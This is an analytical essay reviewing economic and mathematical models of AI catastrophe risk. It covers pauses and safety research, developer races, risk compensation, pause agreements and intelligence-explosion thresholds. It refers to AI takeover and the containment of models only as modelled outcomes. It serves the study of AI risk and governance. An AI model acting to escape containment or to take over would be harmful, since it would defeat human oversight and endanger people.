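The same problem arises with runaway growth. If the state hazard is proportional to capability A, and dA/dt = gA^p, the total hazard up to the blow-up is finite when p is above 2. With h₀ = 0.02, g = 0.7, p = 2.5 and A starting at 1, the risk of catastrophe before the blow-up is less than 6 percent, because capability passes through the dangerous levels so quickly. At p = 1.39, catastrophe is certain before the blow-up. It is implausible that the faster explosion is safer, and the calculation leaves out the hazard from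 the steps.

### What a year of safety research buys

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, combines both kinds of hazard with a stock of safety knowledge, S. Its main equations are

dS/dt = b × y(θ)

hazard = [state(A) + step(A) × dA/dt] × e^(−S)

Gan measures safety knowledge, S, by the protection it gives, so each additional 0.69 of S halves the hazard at every later capability level. The multiplier y is 1 when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute. According to Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, y rises to 2.16 when a paused lab moves its capability compute to safety, and to only 2.74 when safety gets all the compute.

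The value of b is 0.086 a month, or 1.03 a year, which gives the factor of 0.36 mentioned earlier for a year's research (e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36). This rate comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from measurement. In the example, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months. The group put the probability of catastrophe in that period at 75 percent, or about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

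Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing and compute held fixed, and solves for the b that produces a 40 percent risk. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Multiplying that by 0.36 gives 0.49, and waiting adds 0.02, for a total of 0.51, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk. The simulated benefits of pauses therefore depend on a judgment that delay would be this useful. If safety research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75 percent, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57 percent.

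A rate of 1.03 is well above the 0.7 in the simple model, but far too low to keep up with the growth of danger in Gan's scenario. Before accounting for any protection, the hazard at full speed rises about 1,200-fold in 18 months, an average rate of 4.7 a year. Anyone survives at full speed only because the model assumes that the danger ends when capability reaches the top of its range.

A pause works by stopping the growth of danger while safety knowledge keeps growing. It reduces total risk if

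knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > state hazard of standing still

At the start, the left side is 0.086 × 1.39 = 0.119, and the right side is 0.0024. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three of the 18 months, so an early pause protects against nearly all of it. A pause at the usual safety share is no longer worthwhile after month 15.9. By then, the existing systems are already dangerous and less hazard remains.

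The total risk under a permanent pause depends on when the pause begins. At the start, the state hazard is 0.0024 a month and falling at rate b, so the cumulative hazard is 0.0024/0.086, which gives a total risk of less than 3 percent. The final systems begin with a state hazard of about 0.60 a month. Freezing development there would give a cumulative hazard of about 7, and catastrophe would be almost certain even though research continued.

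These results also assume that safety knowledge gained from today's systems still applies to much stronger ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an immediate 12-month pause that moves capability compute to safety cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If half of that knowledge loses its value over the full range of capability, the risk after the pause is about 31 percent. If stronger systems also make safety research three times as productive by the end, the best time to begin the pause moves from the start to month 9.2.

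### Compute growth during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies the hazard equations to two rival countries, one of which starts six months behind. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. A mutual pause with safety research lowers that probability to 27 percent if the pause lasts 12 months, 7 percent if it lasts 24, and 2.3 percent if it lasts 36.

All these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes its development, for example because the winner uses its systems to neutralise the other's. If each country remains dangerous until it completes its own development, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 percent rather than 7 percent, because the follower still has to cross the dangerous range and its safety research is only half as productive. The assumption about how the danger ends changes the risk far more than an extra year of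 pausing does.

In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. A lab that resumes development therefore moves faster than before and spends less time at each dangerous level. This lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points after an early 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing. That result depends on ζ = 1. If faster steps are disproportionately dangerous, a pause could increase the risk because of the compute accumulated during it.

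Compute growth also makes the pause harder to sustain. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. If it cheated after complying for a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months, even though the visible gap in capability would not have changed. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect a secret project and respond.

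Gan models this as a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from a breakout that the other fails to answer in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Reaching that chance in a shorter window takes more monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the assumed monitoring cost, the spending needed exceeds 1.5 once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens after month 18.9.

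An agreement would fail before the 24 months needed to reduce the risk to 7 percent. It would last until month 25.5 if both countries also verified that the follower matched the leader's safety research, or until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. If compute doubled every three months, it would fail after month 10.9.

The dates are less reliable than the mechanism. The game assumes that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, half the figure in the simulations. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. The game also counts a breakout as a success as soon as the follower passes the frozen leader. In the simulations, the leader restarts on schedule and still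 finishes first, so this assumption makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

### When faster growth lowers risk

Pausing looks much worse in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. They study technology in general and begin with pure state hazard, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Acceleration can raise next year's hazard and still lower the total, provided later levels are safe enough for the total to be finite. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also summarises the case for acceleration as fewer dangerous years, though each may be more dangerous.

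Permanent stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe in this model because the hazard never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a world returned to 1924. Annual risk might be lower than today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe. In Gan's model, by contrast, an early pause can last forever with a total risk of less than 3 percent, because safety research continues while capability growth stops.

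The disagreement is largely about what drives safety progress. The table again uses the simple hazard model with a 2 percent starting hazard, and gives the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. Safety improves at a fixed rate per year in the first row, while in the second it speeds up and slows down with capability.

| Safety progress | g = 0.35 | g = 0.7 | g = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, b = 1.03 | 3% | 6% | 100% |
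| Tied to capability, b = 1.47g | 11% | 6% | 3% |

Doubling the growth rate from 0.7 makes catastrophe certain in the first row and halves the risk in the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example of the first case, where safety improves on a fixed schedule and faster growth reduces the chance of survival to zero. AI development probably combines the two cases. Automated safety research speeds up as capability grows, while the pace of legislation and human review mostly doesn't depend on capability.

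Their main argument for the second row is that richer societies give up more consumption for safety. A planner in the model can choose to use only a fraction x of the available technology A, which sets consumption at Ax. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β greater than α. For example, if α = 1 and β = 2, letting x fall as A^(−0.6) makes the hazard fall as A^(−0.2), while consumption still grows as A^0.4. People can therefore become richer and safer at once, even though the technology itself becomes more dangerous. Risk rises at first, while people are poor and want the consumption, and then falls. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

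This is a poor argument for accelerating AI in particular. The basic result requires every technology that affects the hazard, including protective ones, to speed up equally. Recursive self-improvement could instead make AI capability advance much faster than everything else. The wealth effect also requires someone who can restrain the use of technology on everyone's behalf, which competing developers may be unable to do.

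### Risk aversion and the discount rate

Even with agreed probabilities, people can disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Economists describe part of this disagreement with a coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose that AI either causes extinction at once or permanently multiplies everyone's consumption. The largest acceptable risk of extinction is

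1 − (utility of life now)/(utility of life after the gain)

The table assumes, for illustration, that a year of life at today's consumption is worth five times that year's consumption.

| Consumption multiplied by | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 15% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 48% | 17% | 9.1% |
| no limit | 100% | 17% | 9.1% |

At a risk aversion of 1, utility is logarithmic and unbounded, so enough wealth can justify almost any gamble. At 2 or 3, utility has an upper bound, and a hundredfold rise in consumption justifies little more risk than a tenfold rise.

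Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result when they compare scenarios of abundance and extinction after an AI takeover. At what they consider realistic levels of risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small extinction risk, and might refuse to develop the technology if some risk were unavoidable. They find that only unbounded utility can overturn this, a possibility they credit to Jones, and that even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. Their conclusion that the world invests too little in AI safety therefore holds for a wide range of preferences, provided that safety spending reduces the risk.

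The discount rate, which measures how much less people value future benefits than present ones, cancels out of the calculations in the table because the gain and the danger arrive together, but it matters when people can wait. Suppose AI would multiply consumption by ten but carry a 5 percent risk of extinction, and a year's delay would allow more safety research. The table shows how many percentage points the delay must cut from the risk to be worthwhile.

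| Discount rate | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 5% a year | 1.4 | 0.53 |

If waiting a year reduces the risk by one percentage point, three of the four planners would wait. The exception is the planner with a 5 percent discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.

Patience favours delay in this example, which contains only step hazard, but adding state hazard can reverse the effect. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, speeding up can raise the risk over the next few years but lower it over the whole future. A patient planner would then accelerate, while someone who cares mainly about surviving the next decade might prefer to slow down.

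## Who chooses the level of safety when developers compete?

In practice, AI companies choose their own safety levels, and each has to consider what its rivals will do, whereas a planner can weigh extinction against abundance on everyone's behalf. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. In race models, the companies' safety choices determine control strength.

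### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability A, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, A − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger µ is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

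A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − η, where η (eta) is the enmity between teams. At η = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at η = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount x. Its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Each win it takes from the rival raises its payoff from s(1 − η) to s, so the expected gain is xηs/µ. The cost is a less safe AI in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which is x/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the two are equal:

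ηs/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2η)

With two teams, each chooses a safety level s of µ/(2η), or complete safety if that value exceeds 1. When µ = 1 and η = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent. A team without rivals would always choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions in this model is that they reduce a team's chance of winning the race. The model therefore leaves out any risk that would remain if nobody were racing. With n teams, each wins only 1/n of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, and s falls to µ/(nη).

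If each of two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses s = A/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level of s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − η), which is at least as good as long as s is at most Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses Δ/η, the highest safety level at which it won't be overtaken, and this falls to zero when the teams are equally capable.

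The table gives the risk of disaster for µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With µ = 5 and η = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

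Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is lowest when developers do not know how their capabilities compare. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, because rivals who learn that they are close cut corners, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), making capabilities public lowers the risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive.

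People may also respond to a gap differently from the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race, and falling behind drove them toward unsafe development. In the model with public capabilities, a wide gap is the safest situation because the second team gives up. If real teams that fall behind take more risks instead, a wide gap is much less reassuring.

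### When better safety technology buys performance

Armstrong and colleagues keep safety technology fixed, while Robert Trager and four co-authors study what happens when it improves. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents their safety-performance trade-off model, describes a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. A few years later, the deployed systems are as risky as before because the companies have used the breakthrough to build more powerful ones. Economists call this risk compensation.

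An invented example with two firms shows how competition can cancel the whole gain from greater safety capability. Each firm chooses a capability A, and its chance of winning is its share of the two firms' total capability. The winner's system is safe with probability e^(−A/S), where S is the safety capability that both firms share. A firm gets 1 if it wins and its system is safe, and 0 otherwise. When the firms are level, raising A by a small amount x raises a firm's chance of winning by a proportion x/(2A) and lowers the chance that its system is safe by a proportion x/S. These effects balance at A = S/2, so both firms choose that level and the chance of a safe outcome is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent, whatever the value of S. If S doubles, the firms double A and the chance stays at 61 percent, whereas it would rise to 78 percent if they kept A the same.

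This continues until the firms reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is impossible or too expensive. In the next table, the boundary is A = 5, and there is also a pair of cautious firms, each of which loses an extra 1 in a disaster.

| S | Careless firms: A | Chance of safety | Cautious firms: A | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
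| 5 | 2.5 | 61% | 1.25 | 78% |
| 10 | 5 | 61% | 2.5 | 78% |
| 20 | 5 | 78% | 5 | 78% |
| 50 | 5 | 90% | 5 | 90% |

Raising S from 10 to 20 helps only the careless firms, because they have already reached the boundary. Modeling Cooperation similarly suggests that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. The cautious firms are still at least as safe as the careless ones in every row, so this result does not justify carelessness.

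Complete erosion of the safety gain depends on the convenient equations in this example. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that faster racing offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the gain across the improvements tested. For example, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if three racing labs kept half their compute on capability research. But the labs raise that share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

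Better safety technology can increase the risk even without competition. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single lab that gains from capability but also values the world as it would be without AI. Suppose its payoff is A + 1 if its system is safe and 0 after a catastrophe, with the same safety formula as before. Its best choice is A = S − 1. At S = 1 the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. At S = 2 the chance of survival is 61 percent, and at S = 10 it is 41 percent. Early improvements in aircraft safety had a similar effect, since hardly anyone would fly if planes still crashed as often as the earliest prototypes. But once flying was common, further safety work reduced crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

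A larger safety parameter therefore lowers risk if developers gain little from more capability, or if the increase is large enough to take them to the performance boundary. It also lowers risk if an enforced limit or something else holds capability fixed, or if outsiders add the safety work after a lab has settled its plans.

Giving every firm more resources has a similarly ambiguous effect on safety. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, firms buy compute and split it between safety and performance, and higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and the odds against disaster are proportional to safety divided by performance to the power m. Quadrupling both uses of compute then doubles safety and performance, which multiplies the odds against disaster by 2/2^m. If m is above 1, disaster becomes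 more likely. In general, for identical firms, a higher price of compute makes the race safer exactly when m times the exponent for performance exceeds the exponent for safety, and otherwise makes it more dangerous.

### A matchmaker that funds safety

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a way to change developers' choices without a government. The proposal builds on Tan's 2025 race model, in which the value of AI, V, grows over time and developers decide when to deploy.

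In an invented example, the leader loses 1 by deploying first, and each developer loses 10 in a disaster. Deployment is safe with probability 0.8, in which case the leader gets 80 percent of the value V and the follower gets 20 percent. Leading is better than following when 0.64V − 1 is greater than 0.16V, or V is above 2.08. The expected damage of 2 does not affect this comparison because both developers bear it. Leading is profitable only when 0.64V is greater than 1 + 2, or V is above 4.69. Between these two values of V, each developer tries to deploy first even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the Suicide Region. In this example, the range disappears when the chance of disaster falls below 3.3 percent.

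Kapelko's matchmaker arranges deals in which developers share compute, data or research. It charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting speed-up and spends the money on alignment research. Developers join voluntarily if the fee is lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. The threat of exclusion from later deals discourages them from bypassing the matchmaker.

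The fund must make deployment safe enough before the leader reaches the value at which it would deploy. Some of the money leaks, because research meant for safety can also advance capability. In the simpler version of the model, the fund can win this race only if the leaked share is below

aG/(aG + cL)

G is the logarithm of the growth in V still to come before the leader deploys, and L is the amount of safety learning needed. The constant a measures how strongly money speeds up safety, and c measures how strongly it speeds up capability. Above the critical share, no budget is large enough to complete the safety learning in time. In the example, L is ln 30, or 3.4. If a equals c, the critical share is 33 percent when V still has to rise 5.5-fold and 17 percent when it only has to double.

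In a stricter version, safety accumulates over time, and too much money can also cause the race to be lost. The table assumes 10 percent leakage, 10 percent annual background growth in V, a = c = 1 and a remaining 5.5-fold rise.

| Annual budget (arbitrary units) | Years until deployment is safe enough | Years until the leader deploys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27 | 17 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

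Only the middle budget works. Kapelko concludes that limiting leakage is the only reliable intervention, and would fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability across models and benchmarks. But that correlation is a doubtful measure of leakage, because stronger models may score better on a safety test even if the research behind it never helped anyone build a stronger model.

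The race between the fund and the leader also leaves out the speed-up from the deals. If each deal raises the partners' value by 10 percent and the leader makes five a year, V rises 5.5-fold in about three years instead of 17, even with no leakage. The mechanism also creates its own risk compensation. As the chance of safe deployment rises from 80 to 97 percent, the value at which leading beats following falls from 2.08 to 1.72, so developers deploy sooner. The threshold formula is a useful warning about badly targeted safety funding, but it doesn't show that the matchmaker would slow a race.

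### More than one winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues also consider the case in which any developer's AI can cause one, so a trailing developer that takes risks with safety adds to the danger even if it loses the race. If each system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 81 percent with two developers and 59 percent with five.

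Coming second may also be worth something. In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, which is 33 times what the labs would require if they decided jointly. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of that 0.083. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, so the 0.075 depends on that assumption and doesn't measure how strongly the prize motivates real companies.

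The number of competitors still matters here. The labs in Gan's model put 11 percent of compute into capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three and 95 percent when there are four. The risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that development is faster and more dangerous when there are more firms. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because dropping out wouldn't protect them from a rival's disaster.

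The two models can disagree about how rivals respond when one firm slows down. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, rivals should slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals speed up when one lab slows down slightly, if the prize is small relative to what each lab would keep without winning it.

Competition can even delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes some firms that deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage and others that wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much one firm's experience reveals about the dangers of another's system. A model with a single winner cannot represent this learning between firms.

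### More than one kind of safety

Precautions affect a developer's ability to compete in different ways, which a single safety score does not capture. Some improve the product. Jensen and colleagues note that consumers are unlikely to buy self-driving cars that are not both safe and capable, so competition may encourage that kind of safety. Containing a model during internal tests does not benefit customers in this way, so a company in a hurry has more reason to skimp on it.

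Suppose that avoiding disaster requires both reliable behaviour and secure containment, and that each has an independent 60 percent chance of holding. If competition raises the chance of reliable behaviour to 99 percent but lowers the chance of secure containment to 25 percent, the average of the two rises from 60 to 62 percent, while the chance that both hold falls from 36 to about 25 percent.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a single trade-off between safety and usefulness is a good model of reasonable developers in a rush, who give up usefulness for safety when the exchange is worthwhile. The model works poorly when the main obstacle is political, because the loss of usefulness may then explain less than half of whether a safety measure is feasible. A precaution that barely reduces usefulness can still fail for lack of support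 inside a company, and shrinking that loss further would do little to help.

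## How far do the results depend on the form of the equation and the units?

A threshold for control or safety can guide a decision only if it still holds after small changes to the equations behind it. Most of the thresholds so far rest on three convenient assumptions: improvements immediately help with further research, AI systems can do all of the research, and capability has a scale that everyone accepts. Each can be relaxed separately.

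### Delay between an improvement and its use

Training runs take months, and an idea speeds up later research only after developers have built it into a working system. Li and colleagues add this lag, D, to the equation for fully automated research. Research labour then depends on capability at time t − D, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on capability now:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t−D))^λ

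Writing the equation in terms of B = A^β simplifies it to

dB/dt = constant × B(t−D)^r

where r is the returns ratio λ/β. Any fixed lag rules out a blow-up, for the same reason that a minimum testing period does. Growth is still very fast when r is above 1. In the long run, each lag raises B to roughly the power r, which multiplies the logarithm of capability by r. With the central estimate r = 1.386 and a lag of three months, ln A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

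The table applies the two equations to the example with a blow-up at 16.65 months, assuming capability was 1 for the three months before the start.

| Month | A with no lag | A with a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 26 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 380 | 7.8 |
| 24 | blow-up at 16.65 | 52 |
| 36 | – | 4,800 |

A three-month lag therefore matters long before anything becomes infinite. The 6.4-month figure is less useful over this period because the system approaches it only at extremely high capability. From month 24, ln A takes about 11 months to double.

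Li and colleagues warn that their proof depends on where the lag is placed and does not cover systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel. Even a small instantaneous channel can bring the blow-up back. If a tenth of AI research labour benefits from improvements immediately and the rest benefits after three months, capability is at least 4,800 by month 36, and the immediate channel alone would then produce a blow-up within about 15 more months.

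Randomness affects the threshold less. In another version of the model, Li and colleagues treat progress as separate improvements that occur at random times, with no lag. A blow-up is still certain when r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date becomes uncertain. If each improvement raises capability by 1 percent, 90 percent of blow-up dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

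### Generation time

Ord reaches a related result by counting rounds of the feedback loop, in which each AI system helps build its successor. He calls the length of a round the "generation time". Each round adds a finite amount to capability, so capability is still finite after any finite number of rounds. It can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds finish before that date.

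A blow-up therefore requires that the generation times have a finite sum, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, and that the gains in capability have an infinite sum. He illustrates this with Solomonoff's 1985 model. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each doubling halves the time needed for the next, all the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years. Generation times that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not meet the condition, because their sum grows without limit.

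If generation times shrink too slowly, a system does not blow up, however large its gains per generation. Ord compares two systems. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second system blows up. But if both start at A = 1, the first passes 10^600 after four generations, while the second has gained about 2. Whether a system blows up can therefore be a very poor guide to how dangerous it is.

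Shrinking doubling times also do not show that capability will become infinite in finite time. Suppose every round of improvement takes three months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, but capability stays finite because only four rounds fit into a year. Under dA/dt = gA^p with p above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, but this is not true of all accelerating growth.

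Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving the way developers train models takes months. An agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds, but Ord expects these gains to run out unless the model itself changes. This is a judgement about technology that can't be derived from the mathematics. It seems sound as long as some important part of the self-improvement loop involves building or training something.

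A floor on generation time stops capability from reaching infinity in a finite time. In an invented example, each round multiplies capability by 1.5, and the generation time starts at 12 months and falls by a fifth per round. Without a floor, infinitely many rounds fit into 60 months, so capability becomes infinite by month 60. With a floor of one month, capability is about 660 times its starting level at month 60 and keeps growing about 130-fold a year.

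Ord expects a similar sequence if each round raises capability by a fixed proportion. Growth would speed up while generation times fall, become a fast exponential once they reach their minimum, and eventually level off. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no change in the type of growth would be dangerous, because a decade of progress would happen every year.

### When people or compute become the bottleneck

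Full automation makes one kind of research labour a perfect substitute for another, so enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, research consists of many tasks that complement each other, and AI systems can do only some of them. The number of human researchers and the amount of compute are fixed.

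Better technology then helps in two ways. It raises efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Let A stand for the level of technology, and suppose that efficiency rises as A^x while the human-only share falls as A^(−y). A self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these conditions:

efficiency: λx > β

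capability: λy > (1 − σ)β

Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. When σ = 0, tasks cannot substitute for each other. When x = 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar requirement that λ exceed β. The capability condition must also hold.

The limits on total research show why both are necessary. Even with unlimited compute, if AI systems can do 90 percent of the tasks, people still have to do the other 10 percent. With Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, total research is then at most 10^(1/0.39), or about 370, times what the people could do alone. If σ is 0, the limit is only 10 times. However cheap AI becomes to run, this limit rises only if AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

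Fixed compute creates a separate limit. If it supplies AI labour equivalent to ten times the human workforce, total research is at most 11 times what people could do alone. This holds even if AI systems learn to do nearly every task, because the same compute has to be spread over more tasks. Efficiency has to improve fast enough to expand the AI workforce as ideas get harder to find. If compute also grew, say as A^z, the efficiency condition would relax to λ(x + z) > β, and the capability condition would stay the same.

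Tadepalli expresses each condition as a returns ratio that must exceed 1. He estimates the ratio at 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations, and efficiency has the lower ratio in 80 percent. He says the 49 percent depends on the input ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

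The blow-up date also depends strongly on how far the returns ratio is above 1. In the one-equation model, lowering the ratio from its central value of 1.39 to 1.07, with β and the starting growth rate unchanged, delays the blow-up from 16.65 months to about 92.

Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute needed for experiments, which may be a serious bottleneck. If experiments are essential and their supply cannot keep up, research may slow even when both of his conditions hold. On the other hand, his model never reaches full automation. If AI systems could eventually do every task, the capability condition would disappear, but fixed compute would still impose the efficiency condition.

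### Recursive criticality

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* examines a more local question, whether a small advance leads to larger advances later or fades. It measures progress on a logarithmic scale, as the average proportional fall in the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks.

An advance has two opposing effects on research. Recursive gain is the proportional rise in research productivity per unit of progress if developers could use all of the benefit, and operational closure, as before, is the fraction that reaches the next system. Frontier hardening is the proportional fall in productivity as the remaining improvements get harder to find. They combine into a reproduction number:

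reproduction number = closure × recursive gain / hardening

For example, if closure is 0.8, recursive gain is 1.5 and hardening is 1, the reproduction number is 1.2. An advance of 0.1 then raises research productivity by about 12 percent, while hardening lowers it by about 10 percent, so the advance more than reproduces itself.

Suppose research moves at speed v, and a small lead ξ (xi) over the expected path takes a time τ to feed back into research. The lead then follows

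dξ/dt = v × [closure × gain × ξ(t−τ) − hardening × ξ(t)]

Speed multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The delay τ doesn't move the threshold either, because a constant lead balances the equation at a reproduction number of 1 for any τ. But the delay does limit growth, since even with very fast research, the lead can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each delay period. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double.

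The same reasoning applies to subtractive control when p = 1. With a delay, the equation is dA/dt = gA(t−τ) − uA(t), and capability still grows if and only if g is greater than u. If g is 0.5 per year and u is 0.4 per year, a one-year delay reduces growth from 10 percent to about 6.7 percent a year.

If closure, gain and hardening are constant, this model is the delayed model from Li and colleagues on a logarithmic scale. Realised gain corresponds to λ, hardening corresponds to β, and the reproduction number is the returns ratio r. So with a delay, r = 1 is still a threshold, but above it growth is faster than exponential and does not blow up in finite time.

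In practice, hardening may rise as researchers use up the opportunities of a given approach. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives examples that assume a half-year delay and a fixed frontier, where hardening becomes infinite. Their parameters are illustrative.

| Recursive gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to halfway | Years to 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
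| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number stays well below 1, but feedback still brings the 80 percent mark forward by 22 years. With a gain of 3, the reproduction number exceeds 1 only briefly and falls back below it well before halfway. Feedback can therefore matter even if the reproduction number never exceeds 1, and exceeding 1 is not enough to make it last. A new research approach could move the frontier outwards and start another period of amplification.

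The threshold also depends on what is counted as the system. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's advances, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Taken together, the two labs have a reproduction number of 1.1. A regulator could therefore keep each lab's internal loop below 1 and still fail to keep the industry below 1.

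### Changing the scale of capability

Capability has no natural unit like the metre. Suppose one person measures it as A and another as B = A^m, where m is positive. Both scales put systems in the same order. If dA/dt = gA^p, then

dB/dt = mA^(m−1) × gA^p = mgB^(1 + (p−1)/m)

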